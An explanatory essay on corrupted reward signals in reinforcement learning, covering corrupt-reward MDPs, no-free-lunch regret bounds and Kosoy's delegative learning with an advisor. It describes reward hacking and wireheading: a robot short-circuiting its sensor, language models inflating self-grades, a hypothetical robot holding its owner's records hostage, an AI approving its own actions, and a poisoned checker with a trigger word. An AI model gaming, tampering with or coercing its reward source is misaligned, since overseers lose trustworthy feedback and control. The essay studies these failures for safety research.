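# Corrupted Reward Signals in Agent Design: Avoiding Corruption as a Permanent Catastrophe or Estimating It

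## How reward and advice become corrupt

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do from numerical scores called rewards. Over many repetitions, the agent comes to favour actions that have scored well. Designers use this method when they can judge a result more easily than they can specify the steps to reach it. It works only as long as the rewards track what the designers want. If a sensor fails, the scoring program counts the wrong thing, or somebody deceives the person who assigns the scores, the agent keeps learning from a misleading signal, which researchers call corrupt. They disagree about whether the agent should avoid every situation in which the signal is corrupt, estimate the error and correct for it, or stay close to behaviour that people already trust.

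### States, rewards and traps

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For example, a house robot can work in the kitchen or the garden, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other place. On a scale from 0 to 1, its reward is 0.6 for each step in the kitchen and 0.8 for each step in the garden.

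Comparing policies requires adding up rewards over time, so the model needs a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ. A constant reward r, received forever, then adds up to r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the multiplier 1/(1−γ) is 100, so a lifetime in the kitchen is worth 60 and a lifetime in the garden 80. The multiplier is also a rough planning horizon, so this robot plans about a hundred steps ahead.

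Regret is the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it would have received under the best policy for its actual environment. A robot that never leaves the kitchen has a regret of 20. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) multiplies total regret by 1−γ to put it on the scale of a single step, which gives 0.2 here. An agent counts as having learned its environment if its average regret per step approaches zero as the planning horizon lengthens.

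An agent cannot recover from some mistakes. In an example of Kosoy's, an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state, where every action gives a reward of 0. That state is absorbing, meaning that the agent cannot leave it. It is also a trap, because entering it permanently loses a fixed share of the long-run value, so regret grows in proportion to the horizon. An absorbing state that gives a reward of 1 forever is not a trap, and a trap can be a whole region in which the agent still moves about. A second environment swaps the roles of a and b. An agent that does not know which of the two environments it is in has no safe way to find out, so every algorithm must do badly in at least one of them. Kosoy therefore gives the agent an advisor, a person or policy that it can ask to choose an action for one round, and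 calls this delegation. The agent sees which action the advisor took and what resulted.

### True and observed reward

In an ordinary MDP the reward is correct by definition. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, dropped that assumption and introduced the corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP. It keeps the finite sets of states and actions and the transition rule, and adds two functions. The true reward function Ṙ gives each state s the reward that reflects what the designers want. The corruption function C takes a state and a true reward and returns the number that reaches the agent. The observed reward is therefore

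R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where the subscript shows that the distortion can differ from state to state. In a healthy state C_s returns its input unchanged. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. For that state C_s returns 1 whatever the input.

The agent chooses its actions based on the history of states, actions and observed rewards. It never sees Ṙ or C, though it may hold several hypotheses, each a complete description of a possible environment and its corruption. Regret counts only true reward, so an agent can observe the maximum reward at every step and still have the worst possible regret.

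Corruption is harder to deal with than noise. If a noisy sensor errs equally in both directions, averaging many readings gives the right answer. A short-circuited sensor reads 1 on every visit, so more readings don't help. Everitt and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on C, an agent cannot determine from observed rewards alone which of its readings are correct. Their model makes the agent's task easier in another respect, because it assumes the agent always knows which state it is in. The robot, for example, knows that it is standing in the shower but not whether showers are good.

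The CRMDP has no advisor. Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, covers the case with an advisor, using corrupt states in which both the advisor and the reward signal stop being reliable. It makes sense to treat the two failures together, since the person who advises a machine often also scores it.

### Four sources of corruption

A corruption function specifies how far the observed reward is from the true reward, but not why. The cause hardly affects the theorems, but it matters a good deal to an engineer because different causes require different repairs.

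Sometimes reward is corrupt because the designers asked for the wrong thing. An agent trained on a boat-racing video game found a small lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same targets, and it lost every race. The program counted targets, as written, but the designers wanted the boat to win. A small difference in score can be enough to cause this, since Everitt and colleagues put the score from circling at only about 20% above that of a winning strategy.

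In other cases the designers choose the reward well but the measurement fails. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026) describes an agent that tests the security of computer systems by trying to break into them. Under two experimental conditions, the agent uselessly ran one tool over and over, although every run ended in an error. It scored +44.4 in one condition and −8.1 in the other because the tool had logged an empty web address in the first and the real address in the second. By the time the researchers noticed, the learning agents had already trained on the faulty scores. Correcting the records could not undo that training, so the team had to rerun the whole learning comparison.

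Wireheading occurs when an agent takes over the apparatus that measures its reward. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively pressed a lever instead of eating. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, produced a mild form of it by letting small language models grade their own work and using the grade as the reward. On a summarising task, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy reached about 0.20 when an outside measure supplied the reward. When the model graded itself but the grade did not affect the reward, its grades still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. A fair part of the inflation was therefore overconfidence, and the rest came from control over the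 reward. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic while keeping an accuracy of 0.75, which shows that inflation can coexist with real work.

A takeover can target either the program that computes the reward or the information that program receives, a distinction made in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's hypothetical example of the second kind, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. The reward function still works as intended, but it receives a false position.

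A reward signal can be corrupted through the person who gives it, even when the equipment works as designed. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) imagines a household robot whose owner rewards it by remote control. The remote responds only to the owner's fingerprint, and the signal travels over a secure, encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls short of the maximum, so the reward no longer measures how well the robot serves its owner. In a second example, an AI replaces its human advisors. It runs a city according to preferences people submit through a website, learns to submit its own, and soon approves all its own actions. Both examples are hypothetical, but a less dramatic version may occur when language models are trained on human ratings. *Alignment Tampering*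 (2026) argues that such training can reinforce unwanted behaviour, such as brand promotion, even when the data is not poisoned and the model does not know it is in training. An important cause is correlation between quality and bias. If the better answers also happen to be biased, raters who reward quality reward the bias too.

Researchers use the terms differently. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, which covers any way of gaining observed reward that the designers did not intend. They insist on distinguishing wireheading from reward misspecification because misspecification requires a better specification, whereas wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal. Everitt and colleagues prefer the term "reward tampering" for improper influence on the reward process, and they exclude cases like the boat race, where the agent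 merely exploits a badly chosen reward function.

### The robot and the shower

The shower robot is simple enough to use as an example throughout the argument. The house now has three places, and the robot can move between any two in a single step. The kitchen and the garden give the same rewards as before, and the sensor reads correctly in both. The shower has a true reward of 0, but entering it short-circuits the sensor, which then reads 1. The versions of the example differ in what happens after that.

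| Place | True reward | Observed reward, reversible version | Observed reward, permanent version, after the first shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Garden | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the reversible version, the sensor recovers as soon as the robot leaves the shower. A robot that tries the shower for one step and then settles in the garden loses only 0.8 of true reward, out of a lifetime total of 80. But a robot that maximises observed reward never leaves, so it collects an observed total of 100 and a true total of 0, for a regret of 80. Africa and Ting prove that if an action that yields the maximum observed reward is always available, and honest work always yields less, then the manipulating action is best for observed reward at every discount factor, however patient the robot is. Here, that action yields 0.2 more observed reward at the first step,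 and no later reward can make up the difference because no observed reward exceeds 1.

In the permanent version, the sensor reads 1 forever, wherever the robot goes. A CRMDP can represent this only if the state records the sensor's condition as well as the robot's location, because the garden has a different corruption function before and after the accident. The robot can still walk from room to room, but it can never return to a state with a working sensor. This breaks a condition of several of Everitt and colleagues' results, that every state be reachable from every other.

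The short circuit permanently damages only the signal. The garden is still truly worth 0.8, and a robot that remembered this and distrusted its sensor could go back there and do well, so the shower is not a trap by the definition above. But a robot guided by observed reward no longer has any reason to prefer one room to another, and it can no longer use its sensor to learn anything new about the house.

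### Three responses

Avoidance keeps the agent out of corrupt states. In every hypothesis the agent holds, the algorithm replaces each corrupt state with an absorbing state worth zero, then plans as usual. Under the hypothesis that the shower is corrupt, the shower is worth 0 and the garden 80, whatever the sensor would have read, and the calculation is the same in both versions of the house. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning uses this approach and relies on the advisor to show which actions are safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the result as a guarantee, under certain assumptions, that nothing will ever corrupt the agent's reward or advice channel.

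The estimation school treats corruption as a quantity to measure. To measure it, the agent needs either evidence from outside the suspect channel or an assumption about what corruption looks like. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the robot ask a person in the kitchen what showering is really worth. This is an example of decoupled feedback, information about a state other than the one the agent is in. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) uses a simpler device, a game in which a scorekeeper's reports suddenly reverse. One independently verified result shows whether the payouts changed or the scorekeeper began to lie, because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) uses no second source. It assumes that corruption is "spiky", meaning that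 corrupt rewards stand out sharply from those of nearby states, and gives an algorithm that uses this assumption to find the corrupt states.

Designers can also leave open which states are corrupt and limit how far the agent goes in pursuit of observed reward. Quantilisation does this by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the one with the highest score. Other methods tie the agent to a reference policy, a way of behaving that people already trust. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) counts an observed reward as an acceptable stand-in if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy visits, even if the two differ without limit elsewhere. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the stand-in leaves the agent with less true reward than the reference policy would have earned. In the house, suppose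 the reference policy splits its time evenly between kitchen and garden, where observed and true reward agree, and earns 0.7 per step on average. An agent that maximises the same observed reward without restraint moves into the shower and earns a true reward of 0, which counts as reward hacking.

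## What observed rewards alone cannot reveal

The shower robot cannot detect that a short circuit produces its reading of 1, because it could get the same readings in a house where the shower has a high true reward and the sensor exaggerates the value of the garden. Everitt and colleagues calculate how much true reward an agent can lose because of this ambiguity.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class of CRMDPs. Rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function that those values allow. Regret here is the plain sum of lost true reward over t steps, without discounting. A policy's worst-case regret is its regret in whichever environment of the class suits it least. Then for every policy, every starting state and every t,

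worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

The best possible agent can at most halve the worst agent's losses. Longer experience and more computing power don't change this limit, because it applies to every possible rule for choosing an action from a history.

To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror, a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r, so the best state becomes the worst. The corruption function changes to compensate: C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror is then

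C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s),

exactly as in the original. The rules of movement are also the same. The agent therefore meets the same histories with the same probabilities, and since it chooses its actions from the history, it behaves identically in both worlds.

At every step the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over t steps the totals add up to t. Let G be what the policy earns in the original, and let M and m be the most and the least any policy could earn there. In the mirror the policy earns t − G, and the most any policy could earn is t − m, because the worst policy in the original is the best one in the mirror. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have in the original, so choosing the environment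 where it is largest gives the theorem.

In the mirror image of the robot's house, the true reward is 0.4 in the kitchen instead of 0.6, 0.2 in the garden instead of 0.8, and 1 in the shower instead of 0. The sensor in this mirrored house overstates the reward in the kitchen and the garden but reports it correctly in the shower.

| What the robot does | Loss per step, original house | Loss per step, mirrored house |
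|---|---|---|
| Always in the garden | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always in the shower | 0.8 | 0 |
| Always in the kitchen | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Half garden, half shower | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every row adds up to 0.8, so no policy can keep its loss below 0.4 in both houses. Splitting time equally achieves 0.4, but that means not trying to find the better room.

The result does not depend on the details of CRMDPs. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a version for any sufficiently rich set of possible true rewards, using a reward function R and its negative −R as the pair. In the worst case, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value. In the paper's example, only one of two states has any value, and the agent can do no better than alternate between them. With three rooms, any policy spends at most a third of its time in some room, and if only that room has value, the policy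 loses at least two thirds of the attainable value. A robot that picks rooms at random loses no more than this, which is why Everitt and colleagues can summarise their theorem as saying that no agent outperforms a random one.

In the scorekeeper game, Nik Khah also withheld the verified result from language models and asked them whether the scorekeeper was lying. Without that result, an honest scorekeeper and a liar could produce identical text. Each text belonged equally often to either one, so any way of answering would be right half the time. Qwen2.5-72B answered "lying" every time the reports had flipped, and 19% of the time when they had not. The model had to answer with no evidence in the text either way, so its answers reflected its default assumption about scorekeepers.

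An agent cannot work out people's reward function from their behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that any reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Somebody who never showers may dislike showers, or may love them and be very bad at getting what they want. Without an assumption about how people choose, not knowing the reward function is equivalent to having an arbitrarily corrupted reward channel, and the same bound applies. An advisor helps only if the agent can also assume something about the advisor.

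### Few corrupt states and no traps

The theorem allows absurd kinds of corruption, but real sensors don't usually fail everywhere at once, so Everitt and colleagues add a limit. They assume that designers certify some states as safe, such as the laboratory where they built the agent, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. In the robot's house, setting q = 1 excludes the mirrored version, which has two faulty readings. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that no reading is off by more than a small amount, but rejected this because all their examples, including the shower, violate it.

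They also make the environment easy in other ways. The agent can reach every state from every other, so there are no traps, and it can stay in any state indefinitely. High rewards are plentiful, since at least half the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Everitt and colleagues concede that agents outside toy problems can seldom stay wherever they choose. They assume it partly because a failure under favourable conditions is more telling.

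Two agents face this test. One maximises the observed reward it expects. The other treats observed reward only as evidence. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about the environment and its corruption, and maximises the true reward it expects given its readings. If it concludes that the shower is probably corrupt and worthless, it stays out. Theorem 16 of the paper shows that this second agent can still fail as badly as the first. For any number n of risky states, and any q of at least 2, there is a class of environments satisfying all these assumptions in which both agents' worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n.

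An agent visits ten risky rooms and gets the readings 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It then settles permanently in the room with the highest expected true reward given its prior, which in this example is the room that reads 1. Everitt and colleagues construct another environment with the same ten readings, in which two sensors are wrong. The room that reads 1 is truly worth 0.1, and the room that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1. This environment is allowed because only two rooms are corrupt and the true rewards are the same ten values in a different order. The agent gets the same readings as before, so it settles in the same room and earns 0.1 per step instead of a possible 1. Its average loss approaches 0.9. In a house of a hundred rooms, with rewards in steps of 0.01, two faulty sensors can cause a loss of 0.99 per step, although 98% of the readings are correct.

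Distrusting perfect scores does not solve this problem, because a corrupt state can display any reward the agent comes to favour. If the agent's prior leads it to prefer the room with an observed reward of 0.8, there is an environment in which that room's true reward is 0.1.

For the agent that uses reward as evidence, the proof assumes that in at least one environment of the class, one state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has visited every state. This condition holds for all priors except a set of measure zero, though some highly uniform priors may fail it by leaving states tied. For the agent that maximises observed reward, the proof needs no condition on the prior, only a class in which exactly one state has an observed reward of 1.

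How worrying this is depends on how likely the bad environment is. By definition, the evidence-using agent earns as much true reward as possible on average, according to its own prior. Theorem 16 shows that it does terribly in one environment it considers possible, though perhaps very improbable. Faults that struck rooms at random would seldom hit the one the agent prefers. But in the boat race and the shower, the agent prefers the corrupt states because it searches for high readings and corruption produces them. In a simulation by Everitt and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and a single goal tile gave a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, the average observed reward was 0.92 and the average true reward was about 0.01. The result was practically the same with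 four goal tiles.

Results from language-model training support the same conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that mark a language model's answers. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct marks. In another, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rewarded wrong answers containing the trigger "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and they cite the CRMDP results as earlier theory that agrees. But the theory does not yet cover the training methods used for language models, and they list a theory of exploitable errors as the largest gap in the field.

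### Self-observation

The agent in the ten rooms cannot discover which two sensors are wrong because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. The robot can measure the shower's reward only from inside the shower, where its sensor fails. It cannot check that measurement from the garden, because a reading taken there covers only the garden's reward.

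Observed rewards may not determine the true rewards, even in a house with two rooms and rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose the first room reads 0, the second reads 1, and at most one reading is wrong. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. The robot can exclude only 1 and 0, which would require both readings to be wrong. This is enough for it to choose the second room, which is at least as good as the first in all three remaining cases. If both readings may be wrong, the robot can no longer exclude 1 and 0, and the second room may be the worse choice.

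Decoupled feedback lets the agent cross-check its sources, but this works only if corruption is limited. If every state may be corrupt, the agent cannot tell whether all its sources are correct or all err in the same way.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem applies if the designers know exactly how observed reward relates to true reward, because they can then calculate one from the other. Otherwise, the agent needs partial knowledge from a source other than its rewards. Suppose the designers certify that the sensor is accurate in the kitchen and the garden. The robot still doesn't know what the shower is worth, but if it stays in the garden, it now loses at most 0.2 per step, and only if the shower is truly worth 1. If a reliable person could tell it the shower's value, it could avoid even this loss. Avoiding the shower and learning its value both depend on knowledge from outside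 the readings, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either approach.

Each of the three responses brings in such knowledge differently. Kosoy's avoidance method needs hypotheses that mark the right states as corrupt, and an advisor who is reliable outside those states. Methods that limit departures from a reference policy need grounds for trusting that policy. Among the estimation methods, Mancuso and colleagues assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than a known distance between them, and they detect corrupt readings that break this rule. Their test would miss the shower, because its true reward is 0.8 below the garden's. The distance between the two must therefore be at least 0.8, and the two readings, 1 and 0.8, differ by only 0.2. In language-model training, Gupta and Joshi report that methods for correcting a checker's errors need to know how often it errs,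 which researchers estimate from a labelled sample or with a second checker. *Rate or Fate?* by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) shows that a checker that is better than chance mainly slows learning, while one that is worse than chance trains the model towards wrong answers.

Theorem 16 also concerns only two particular agents, and Everitt and colleagues show that quantilisation achieves a much better worst case under the same assumptions. The theorem assumes that the agent can leave every state it enters, so any loss from initial exploration becomes negligible in the long-run average. In the version of the shower example where the robot cannot leave, it needs its outside knowledge before it starts to explore.

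## Corruption as an inescapable state worth nothing

Kosoy's method gets this outside knowledge from an advisor and uses it to keep the agent out of corrupt states, without estimating their true value.

### The case for staying out

Kosoy gives the example of an agent that could scramble a person's brain so that the person always gave it high rewards, and asks whether an agent should ever explore such a state. Exploring it would do terrible and perhaps permanent harm, and the agent would learn nothing from the rewards, because the altered person would give high ones whatever it did. Rohin Shah, a researcher who had raised doubts about the method, agreed that the agent should not explore this state.

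The same reasoning applies to milder cases. Everitt and colleagues' theorems show that observed rewards alone cannot establish what a corrupt state is worth, so an agent that ignores the rewards it observes there loses no reliable evidence. Its choice also no longer depends on how high the corrupt reading is. A robot that estimates the shower's value has to get it nearly right. If its estimate is 0.81, it prefers the shower to the garden, and in the permanent version of the house it cannot repair the sensor afterwards.

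Kosoy also argues that much seemingly hostile behaviour comes from ignorance. An agent that takes over its own reward channel can be described equally well as working against its designers or as not knowing which states are corrupt. An advisor who avoids those states can supply the missing knowledge. Kosoy extends this argument to a hypothesis that predicts everything correctly for years and then, at a critical moment, makes a false prediction that would lead the agent into a catastrophe. If the agent also holds the true hypothesis, the two predictions about the critical action differ, which makes the agent delegate.

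### The inverse version

Kosoy first worked this out in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers the reward function from someone's behaviour instead of receiving rewards. Kosoy's agent doesn't know the environment or the reward function. It learns by delegating to an advisor who knows both and watching what the advisor does.

The advisor need not be perfect. The probability that it takes an action is at most e^(−βL) times the probability of its most likely action, where L is the share of the best achievable value that the action gives up and β measures how rational the advisor is. Suppose the planning horizon is 1,000 steps, β is 200, and there are three actions. One leads to a trap with a reward of 0 forever, one wastes a step, and one gives a reward of 1. The trap gives up all the value, so L is 1 and the advisor enters it with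 a probability of at most e^(−200), which is practically never. A wasted step gives up only a thousandth of the value, so the factor is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, and the advisor may waste almost half its steps. The agent delegates for a while, sees which action the advisor takes most often, and then takes that action every time, so it ends up doing much better than the advisor.

Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret approaches zero as the horizon grows, if β grows faster than the two-thirds power of the horizon. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, that power is 100.

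In this version, corruption is an event that the agent cannot undo, such as sabotage of the channel between advisor and agent, or manipulation or replacement of the advisor. Kosoy assumes that some policy can avoid the event for much longer than the planning horizon while still earning nearly the maximum reward. Until the event, the advisor must act as if corruption would make the agent minimise the true reward from then on; afterwards, the advisor may do anything. Formally, every reward after the event is set to the lowest average reward that any policy could obtain from that point. Because these rewards are constant, nothing a corrupted advisor does can affect the total. This simplifies the proof, since the advisor can be treated as if it had stayed reliable.

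Kosoy concedes that this requirement is "much too strong". By the time corruption occurs, the agent may know its environment well enough to recognise the corruption and continue without the advisor. Even an agent with only its prior would usually do better than the worst possible policy. The advisor must nevertheless treat corruption as if neither were true. Kosoy's *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* soon gave a more general definition that also allows partial corruption.

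### Replacing the corrupt states

Later that year, Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* introduced delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent observes rewards directly and so depends less on the advisor. The method still assigns a fixed value to everything after corruption, but that value is now zero.

Each hypothesis divides the states of its environment into corrupt and uncorrupt ones. The construction replaces all the corrupt states with a single new state, ⊥, and leaves transitions between uncorrupt states unchanged. For example, if an action would have led to the shower with probability 0.1 and to a flooded cellar, where the sensor also fails, with probability 0.05, it now leads to ⊥ with probability 0.15. From ⊥, every action leads back to ⊥. The uncorrupt states keep their rewards, and ⊥ has a reward of 0, the lowest possible because the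 method requires nonnegative rewards. The agent can then use an ordinary planning algorithm on the altered hypotheses. Kosoy describes the modification as rather trivial, and in a sense it is, because it treats corruption as another trap.

An altered hypothesis also predicts that the agent will observe a special signal when it enters ⊥, but the real world never produces this signal. If the robot stepped into the shower, it would see an ordinary bathroom, and by the rules of probability it would have to reject every hypothesis under which the shower was corrupt. The construction therefore protects the agent only by keeping it out of corrupt states, since it gives the agent no way to recognise corruption from the inside.

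Two hypotheses must also assign the same reward to the state that results from a given history, unless at least one of them classifies that state as corrupt. The robot can therefore hold one hypothesis under which the shower's reading of 1 is correct and another under which the shower is corrupt and worthless. But it cannot hold a hypothesis under which the garden is uncorrupt, reads 0.8 and is truly worth 0.2.

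This condition and the requirement that the agent start in an uncorrupt state let the method avoid the no-free-lunch theorem. In the mirrored house, the sensor overstates the rewards of the kitchen and the garden, so a hypothesis describing that house must count both rooms as corrupt. A robot that starts in the kitchen would then start in a corrupt state. The method does not allow this, so the designers' assumptions exclude the mirrored house before the robot takes its first step.

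### What the advisor must do

Kosoy calls the advisor "locally sane" if it behaves sensibly in uncorrupt states. To define this, Kosoy separates losses by how they depend on the horizon. When the discount factor is close to 1, the best average reward that the agent can achieve from state s is

V(s, γ) = V⁰(s) + V¹(s)·(1−γ) + ½V²(s)·(1−γ)² + …

V⁰ is the average reward in the very long run. A trap lowers it. Wasting one step leaves V⁰ unchanged and shows up only in the next term, which shrinks as the horizon grows. The advisor is locally sane if four conditions hold in every uncorrupt state:

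1. The advisor takes no action that could lead to a corrupt state.
2. It takes no action that lowers the long-run average the agent can still achieve, so it never enters a trap.
3. With a probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is also best by the V¹ term, meaning one that doesn't waste even a fixed amount of reward.
4. Some action that is best up to and including the V² term is certain to lead to an uncorrupt state.

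Such an advisor can still perform poorly. Suppose it moves at random between the kitchen and the garden and never goes near the shower. It satisfies the conditions for any ε below one half, because each visit to the kitchen reduces the total reward by only 0.2, which does not affect what the agent can achieve in the long run, and the advisor chooses the garden half the time. But it averages only 0.7 per step. An agent that always delegated would also average 0.7, whereas one that learns from the advisor which actions are safe, and from its own rewards which of them are best, can reach 0.8.

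The fourth condition, which concerns the house more than the advisor, excludes environments in which the best policy has to pass through corrupt states. If the shower's sensor were broken but showering were truly worth 1, a robot that stayed out would give up 0.2 at every step, and the guarantee would not apply. The first condition is just as demanding, because it rules out even a tiny chance of corruption. Kosoy admits that these requirements are unrealistic for human advisors, who would already have to be capable of avoiding every catastrophe.

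### The algorithm

The designers give the agent N hypotheses, each describing how the environment works, which states are corrupt and how the advisor behaves. The agent alters each one as described above and starts by giving them all equal probability. Kosoy's 2019 paper sets out the procedure as a program, which runs as follows:

1. At the start of every interval of T steps, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current probabilities, and finds the best policy for it.
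2. At each step in the interval, it considers the action that this policy recommends.
3. It compares this action with every hypothesis it still holds. If, under all of them, there is some chance that the advisor would take the action here, the agent takes it.
4. If there is even one hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it, the agent delegates.
5. The agent then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
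6. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, δ.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, or delegates if no action passes.

In step 3, the agent only looks up what its hypotheses imply about the advisor. It doesn't consult the advisor, so the check takes no human time. The agent delegates when its hypotheses disagree, and the advisor's action helps settle the disagreement.

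Discarding hypotheses in step 6 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without this step, a single far-fetched hypothesis could block an action for a very long time. A policy with a fixed chance of entering a trap, however small, would have a regret that grows in proportion to the horizon. Kosoy therefore sets δ according to the horizon, so that the risk falls as the horizon lengthens and the agent has more to lose. This requires the designers to choose the horizon in advance.

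### Two doors

Suppose the robot starts in a hallway with a reward of 0 and two unmarked doors. One leads to the garden and the other to the permanent version of the shower. The discount factor is 0.99. The robot assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, one for each arrangement of the doors, and the shower is corrupt under both.

If the robot guesses, it receives 0 for the first step and then has an equal chance of receiving 0.8 on every later step or 0 on every later step. Its expected average is ½ × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.4. A wrong guess is worse than falling into an ordinary trap in one respect, because the robot doesn't find out that it guessed wrong. The sensor reads 1 in the shower and would have read only 0.8 in the garden, so the mistake looks like a success.

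The algorithm never guesses which door leads to the garden. Suppose it samples the hypothesis that the garden is on the right, so the best action is to open the right-hand door. Under the other hypothesis, that door leads to the shower and the advisor would never open it, so the robot delegates. The advisor opens the door to the garden, which eliminates the false hypothesis. The robot's average reward is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, the same as if it had known where the garden was from the start.

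This assumes that the advisor acts immediately. The conditions also allow an advisor who waits in the hallway and opens the right door in only one round out of ten. The robot keeps delegating until the advisor opens the door, because the advisor's waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses and so provides no evidence. In this case, the robot averages about 0.73 over 100 steps and almost 0.80 over 10,000, because the delay takes up a smaller share of the longer run.

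In a comment on Kosoy's 2017 post, Michael Cohen objects that the result seems to hold only for environments in which the agent can get from every state to every other, in which case the theorem would not apply to environments with traps. He refers to a line in the proof that assumes the agent can reach every state from its starting point. This assumption only excludes states that could never occur. The example meets it and still contains a trap, because the robot can reach both the garden and the shower from the hallway but, in the altered hypotheses, can never return from the shower.

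### Why the losses shrink

Under all these conditions, Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret per step is

O((1−γ)^(1/4)).

This notation means that, for long enough horizons, the regret is at most some constant times (1−γ)^(1/4). Making the horizon sixteen times as long halves the bound. Total regret over n steps grows roughly as n^(3/4), slightly faster than the n^(2/3) in the inverse version, which held the advisor to a stricter standard. If the agent has infinitely many hypotheses that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, its regret still approaches zero, but the theorem gives no rate.

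The proof begins with the altered hypotheses, where corruption is a trap. As long as the agent still holds the true hypothesis, every action it takes is one the real advisor might have taken, so none of them can lead to a trap or a corrupt state. The agent can still lose reward in four ways.

The agent may discard the true hypothesis. Each time it discards a hypothesis, the chance that the hypothesis is true is at most δ. It can discard at most N − 1 hypotheses, so the total risk of this mistake is at most (N − 1)δ. In the worst case, the agent then loses all the value it could have obtained.

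The agent may also end an interval in an inconvenient place, because it follows one plan for T steps before possibly switching to another. Because every action was safe, it can recover with a limited loss, which Kosoy measures with a quantity t̄. In the robot's house, this loss is at most 0.8, from being one step away from the garden. Longer intervals mean fewer switches, so the average loss is proportional to t̄/T.

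The agent sometimes follows a false hypothesis, but the proof shows that it cannot keep losing much reward this way without learning something. If following the sampled hypothesis brings in less reward than following the true one would, then the rewards depend on which hypothesis is true, so observing them provides information. The information gained in an interval is at least 2δ times the square of the expected shortfall in reward. Because the agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, it can gain at most ln N units of information, which caps the sum of the squared shortfalls. This argument works only because the agent stays in uncorrupt states, where observed rewards are true rewards; in a corrupt state such as the shower, more observations would make matters worse.

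The remaining loss comes from delegation, since a sane advisor may choose poorly. The proof limits this in a similar way. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so it can expect to learn something from each delegation. The expected number of delegations over the agent's entire life is at most

ln N / (δ · ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^((1−ε)/ε))).

The numerator is the information the agent lacks at the start, and the denominator is the least it gains on average from one delegation. For ε = 0.1, there is always a disagreement at least as informative as the following one. The advisor takes one action 3.7% of the time, averaged over the hypotheses, but never takes it under hypotheses with a combined probability of at least δ. Seeing whether the advisor takes that action gives the agent at least 0.038δ units of information.

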